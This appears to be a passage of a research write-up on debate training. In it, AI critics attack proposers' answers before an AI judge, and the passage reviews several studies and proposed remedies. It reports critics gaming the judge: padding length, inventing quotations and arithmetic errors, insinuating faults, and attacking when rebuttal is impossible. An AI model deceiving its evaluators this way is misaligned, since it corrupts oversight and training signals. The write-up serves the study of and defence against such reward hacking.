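Kenton and colleagues gave their critic "Honest Broker" instructions, which put truth ahead of winning and described misleading the judge as a failure in its role. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but it rarely did so late in training.

Some of the critic's objections identified steps that the proposer had in fact skipped or left unjustified, and these convinced the judge. In others, the critic complained that the problem was ambiguous, for instance because it didn't specify real or complex numbers. Those complaints sometimes won a few votes but rarely a majority. Even a few votes were better for the critic than agreeing, for which it could expect nothing.

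Even an accurate objection can mislead the judge, whose task was to rule only on the final answer. For example, a solution can skip a step and still reach the right answer.

Other objections made no definite claim. In one problem, the task was to find x + y, given that y = (3/4)x and x^y = y^x. The proposer correctly found x = 256/81 and y = 64/27. The critic asked the judge to look carefully at the derivative of (ln t)/t, implying an error without identifying one. The derivative was correct, and the answer didn't depend on it, because the proposer had found x by taking logarithms and then checked both values in the original equation. The proposer defended the derivative in a rebuttal, and the judge accepted the solution.

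### Winning by length

In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic soon won on almost all problems. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's preference for longer text. When the critic wins almost every time, correct and incorrect solutions both score close to zero, so the proposer has little to learn from.

Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words restored the balance. Training went similarly under all three limits, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive, used bold type, and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy stayed steady.

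Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, debate training will probably end with the critic exploiting the judge. The benefits they report therefore depend on someone balancing the game first. A developer without an answer key could notice a critic that wins almost every debate. But if the critic won 60% of debates when only half of the answers were wrong, the developer could not detect the problem from the win rate.

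Word limits also restrict honest critics. The critic in the problem about three positive numbers needed only to make the short point that no such numbers produce the proposed value. A subtle error may need a longer explanation, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their limits rule out longer explanations even where they might help the judge. Word limits would probably hinder critics of a research plan more, because an objection to a plan may depend on several assumptions at once.

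### Bluffing in front of a weak judge

A short critique can still be false. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the weakened judge, the critic came to rely mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the proposer's solution or claimed the proposer had misread the problem, and it added bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Almost all its valid critiques were about copying mistakes. When the researchers also told the critic to mislead, it made up arithmetic errors, and training didn't correct this.

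The weakened judge often accepted these claims, although an invented quotation is one of the easiest falsehoods to detect. The judge only had to look for the quoted words in the solution. It had also been told to ignore persuasive language and warned that the critic would look for flaws even in correct solutions. The standard judge had the same warning and usually worked through the mathematics, so the warning seems to help only a judge that can check the claims.

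The critic in the MATH experiment with Qwen debaters learned a similar strategy. It attacked every solution in harsh, emotional language, often for falling short of a complete proof, although the experiment scored only final answers. In the long format, it learned to agree at first and then condemn the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply.

These attacks explain why the weak judge came to reject so many correct solutions after about 50 training steps, or roughly 25,000 debates. The stronger judge also came to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller. Each speech could be about 550 words long, more than three times the highest limit in the Google DeepMind study. The extra length may have helped the critic, but that judge was also a much smaller model, so the comparison can't show how much length mattered.

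### Why the proposer can still improve

The proposers in both studies became more accurate even though their judges accepted many false attacks. This is possible as long as the judge still accepts correct solutions more often than wrong ones.

Suppose a judge working alone accepts 90% of sound answers and 80% of flawed ones. If the critic bluffs every time, and the judge believes 60% of the bluffs whether or not the answer is sound, the judge accepts 36% of sound answers and 32% of flawed ones. Sound answers still have an advantage, but it shrinks from 10 percentage points to 4. If each answer receives a single verdict, training needs about eleven times as many verdicts to detect the smaller advantage equally well. The advantage grows again if the critic also catches some real copying mistakes.

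An invented quotation doesn't depend on what the proposer wrote, so it works about equally well against any answer. Such bluffs add noise to the rewards without pushing the proposer toward a particular kind of answer.

Objections that work better against correct answers than wrong ones would be much more harmful. For example, an objection about missing steps might succeed against a short, correct solution but fail against a long, wrong one that spells everything out. The proposer would then learn to pad its solutions, and enough objections of this kind could make wrong answers earn more reward than correct ones. Neither study found this happening, but nothing in the critic's reward prevents it.

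### Knowing the truth and getting it across

The critic's reward stopped rising early in the main Google DeepMind runs. Kenton and colleagues ran their two tests with true answers to find out whether the critic had reached the limit of its ability.

With the proposer frozen, the critic learned to classify solutions well, but it was slow to learn how to lead the judge to the right verdict, which required supporting correct solutions as well as refuting wrong ones. The two reward curves measure different tasks, so their heights aren't comparable, but the critic evidently had trouble getting the judge to reach verdicts that it could reach itself.

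This suggests that the main limitation lies in the interaction between the critic and the judge, more than in the critic's ability to recognize a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may be too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may change its verdict too rarely.

A judge's stubbornness alone could slow a critic's learning. Suppose the judge is right about 75% of solutions without help, and even a perfect critique corrects only one in five of its mistakes. If the critic is rewarded when the judge is right, its average reward rises only from 0.75 to 0.80 as it goes from useless to perfect. A critic rewarded for its own correct verdicts could go from 0.50, by guessing, to 1, so it has ten times as much to gain from the same knowledge.

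The critic may still be part of the problem. It could recognize a wrong solution from an overall impression without being able to locate the mistake, much as the models of Saunders and colleagues seemed to detect flaws that they didn't mention in their critiques. A more attentive judge wouldn't fix that. Repeating the persuasion test with a stronger judge would help separate the two explanations, because the critic would no longer be limited by a judge that is slow to change its mind.

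### Critics that agree too readily

By contrast, the untrained critics in Elasky and colleagues' experiments seldom invented objections. They were free to agree, and most of their mistakes came from endorsing wrong answers, especially on the ARC puzzles.

As a result, judges could listen to these critics without rejecting more correct answers. On the three pairs that benefited from debate, the judge rejected correct answers about as often after a debate as after a consultancy. Elasky and colleagues again found that debate didn't affect this rate when they added mathematics problems.

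The Google DeepMind critic also conceded often before training changed its behavior. Untrained critics may therefore tend to agree in general, and a reward of 1 − r pushes them toward disagreement. Some of that push is useful, because a critic that endorses wrong answers lets flawed proposals survive. But the reward keeps pushing the critic toward disagreement even after it disagrees often enough.

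### Paying the critic to agree

One remedy is to give the critic a fixed reward for agreeing, so that it attacks only when it expects a larger reward from the judge. The fixed reward has to be larger than what the critic would get for an invalid critique and smaller than what it would get for a valid one.

In the earlier invented example, a judge that believed 20% of spurious critiques rejected 28% of the sound answers under attack. It rejected 76% of answers in which the critic had found a real flaw. If the reward for accepting an answer were between 0.28 and 0.76, the critic would therefore accept answers it knew to be sound and attack answers it knew to be flawed.

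| Spurious critiques the judge believes | Payments that work |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| 50% | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| 70%, as many as valid critiques | 0.73 to 0.76 |

The remedy therefore works best with a judge that already resists bluffs. A developer would also have to find the range without an answer key, and the range would narrow as the critic learned to bluff better. Kenton and colleagues allowed draws in preliminary runs. Draws also let a critic avoid an all-or-nothing contest, but those runs did no better than training on the judge alone.

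Other fixes address particular tricks. A program could check whether quotations appear in the solution, as in the debates about hidden stories. The researchers who ran the MATH experiment suggest penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that its objection is spurious, or having both sides give their last speeches at the same time. They had not tested either idea, and they worry that blocking one trick may only lead the critic to a subtler one.

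### Having someone check the fault

A more thorough remedy is to reward the critic for naming a real fault, whether or not the criticism persuades anyone. In *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic), Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on biographies and programs.

They treat an answer as correct only if it meets every requirement that applies to it. A biography has to get every fact right, and a program has to work on every input. Checking everything may be expensive or impossible, so the critic chooses what to check:

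1. The proposer writes several answers to the same request.
2. For each answer, the critic names one requirement that the answer probably fails, such as a particular fact or test input.
3. An outside validator checks only that point. For biographies, it compares the fact with Wikipedia.
4. If the answer fails the check, the critic receives 1 and the proposer 0. Otherwise the proposer receives 1 and the critic 0.
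5. Both models learn from the results.

The proposer tries to maximize its average reward, R, which is 1 when the answer passes the check and 0 when it fails, and the critic tries to minimize it. The critic still receives 1 minus R, as in the Google DeepMind study, but eloquence can't change the result of the check. A perfect critic would name a failed requirement whenever there was one, so only a fully correct answer would pass.

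Wu and colleagues compared the method with two alternatives on eight-sentence biographies. One used a learned model to score each biography as a whole, and the other checked every fact. The proposer was Qwen3-8B, and the test covered 50 people who weren't in the training set.

| Training method | Facts that were correct | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3% | None |
| Learned scoring model | 72.3% | None |
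| Check every fact | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| Check the fact the critic names | 88.9% | 76,800 |

The critic's method did slightly better than checking every fact and needed less than a fifth of the checks. The gains on programming were smaller. Average scores across several benchmarks rose from 50.8 to 53.2 for one Qwen model and from 55.1 to 56.6 for another.

Even late in training on biographies, about 60% of the facts the critic challenged were correct. A judge that believed the critic would have penalized the proposer for many of these correct facts. With the validator, the proposer instead received full reward whenever the critic challenged a correct fact.

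Wu and colleagues also tested the smaller Qwen3-4B with random labels in place of the validator's results. The share of correct facts fell to 60.7%, slightly below the untrained model's 61.9%. The critic is therefore useful only if the validator is reliable. A validator with consistent blind spots could be more dangerous than a random one, because the critic could learn to search for its mistakes.

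The same experiments give some evidence on whether the critic needs to keep learning. With a frozen critic, the proposer got 82.5% of its facts correct, compared with 81.7% with a critic that trained alongside it. But the proposer with the frozen critic had learned to say less. It gave about 18 correct facts and 4 wrong ones per biography, compared with about 22 and 5 when the critic kept training.

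In programming, the share of a frozen critic's test inputs that exposed real bugs fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The proposer paired with the trained critic ended up solving 93.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard programming test, and the one with the frozen critic solved 92.1%. The gap is only two problems out of 164, so the frozen critic's decline is the better reason to keep training the critic.

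Wikipedia and test runs are good ways to validate answers, but nothing comparable exists for a research plan, so the judge would have to check it. A developer could ask the judge to rule only on the fault the critic names, as in doubly-efficient debate. The judge would then no longer have to solve the whole problem after finding a mistake in the solution. Kenton and colleagues consider that requirement a major difficulty in their own setup.

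The judge would still have to decide whether the fault matters. Any false statement makes a biography worse, but a proof can contain a harmless slip, and a plan can rest on a doubtful assumption that doesn't affect its conclusion. If the critic were rewarded for every real fault, it could defeat sound answers by listing trivial faults. If only serious faults counted, the critic would have a reason to exaggerate, and the judge would again have to resist persuasion.
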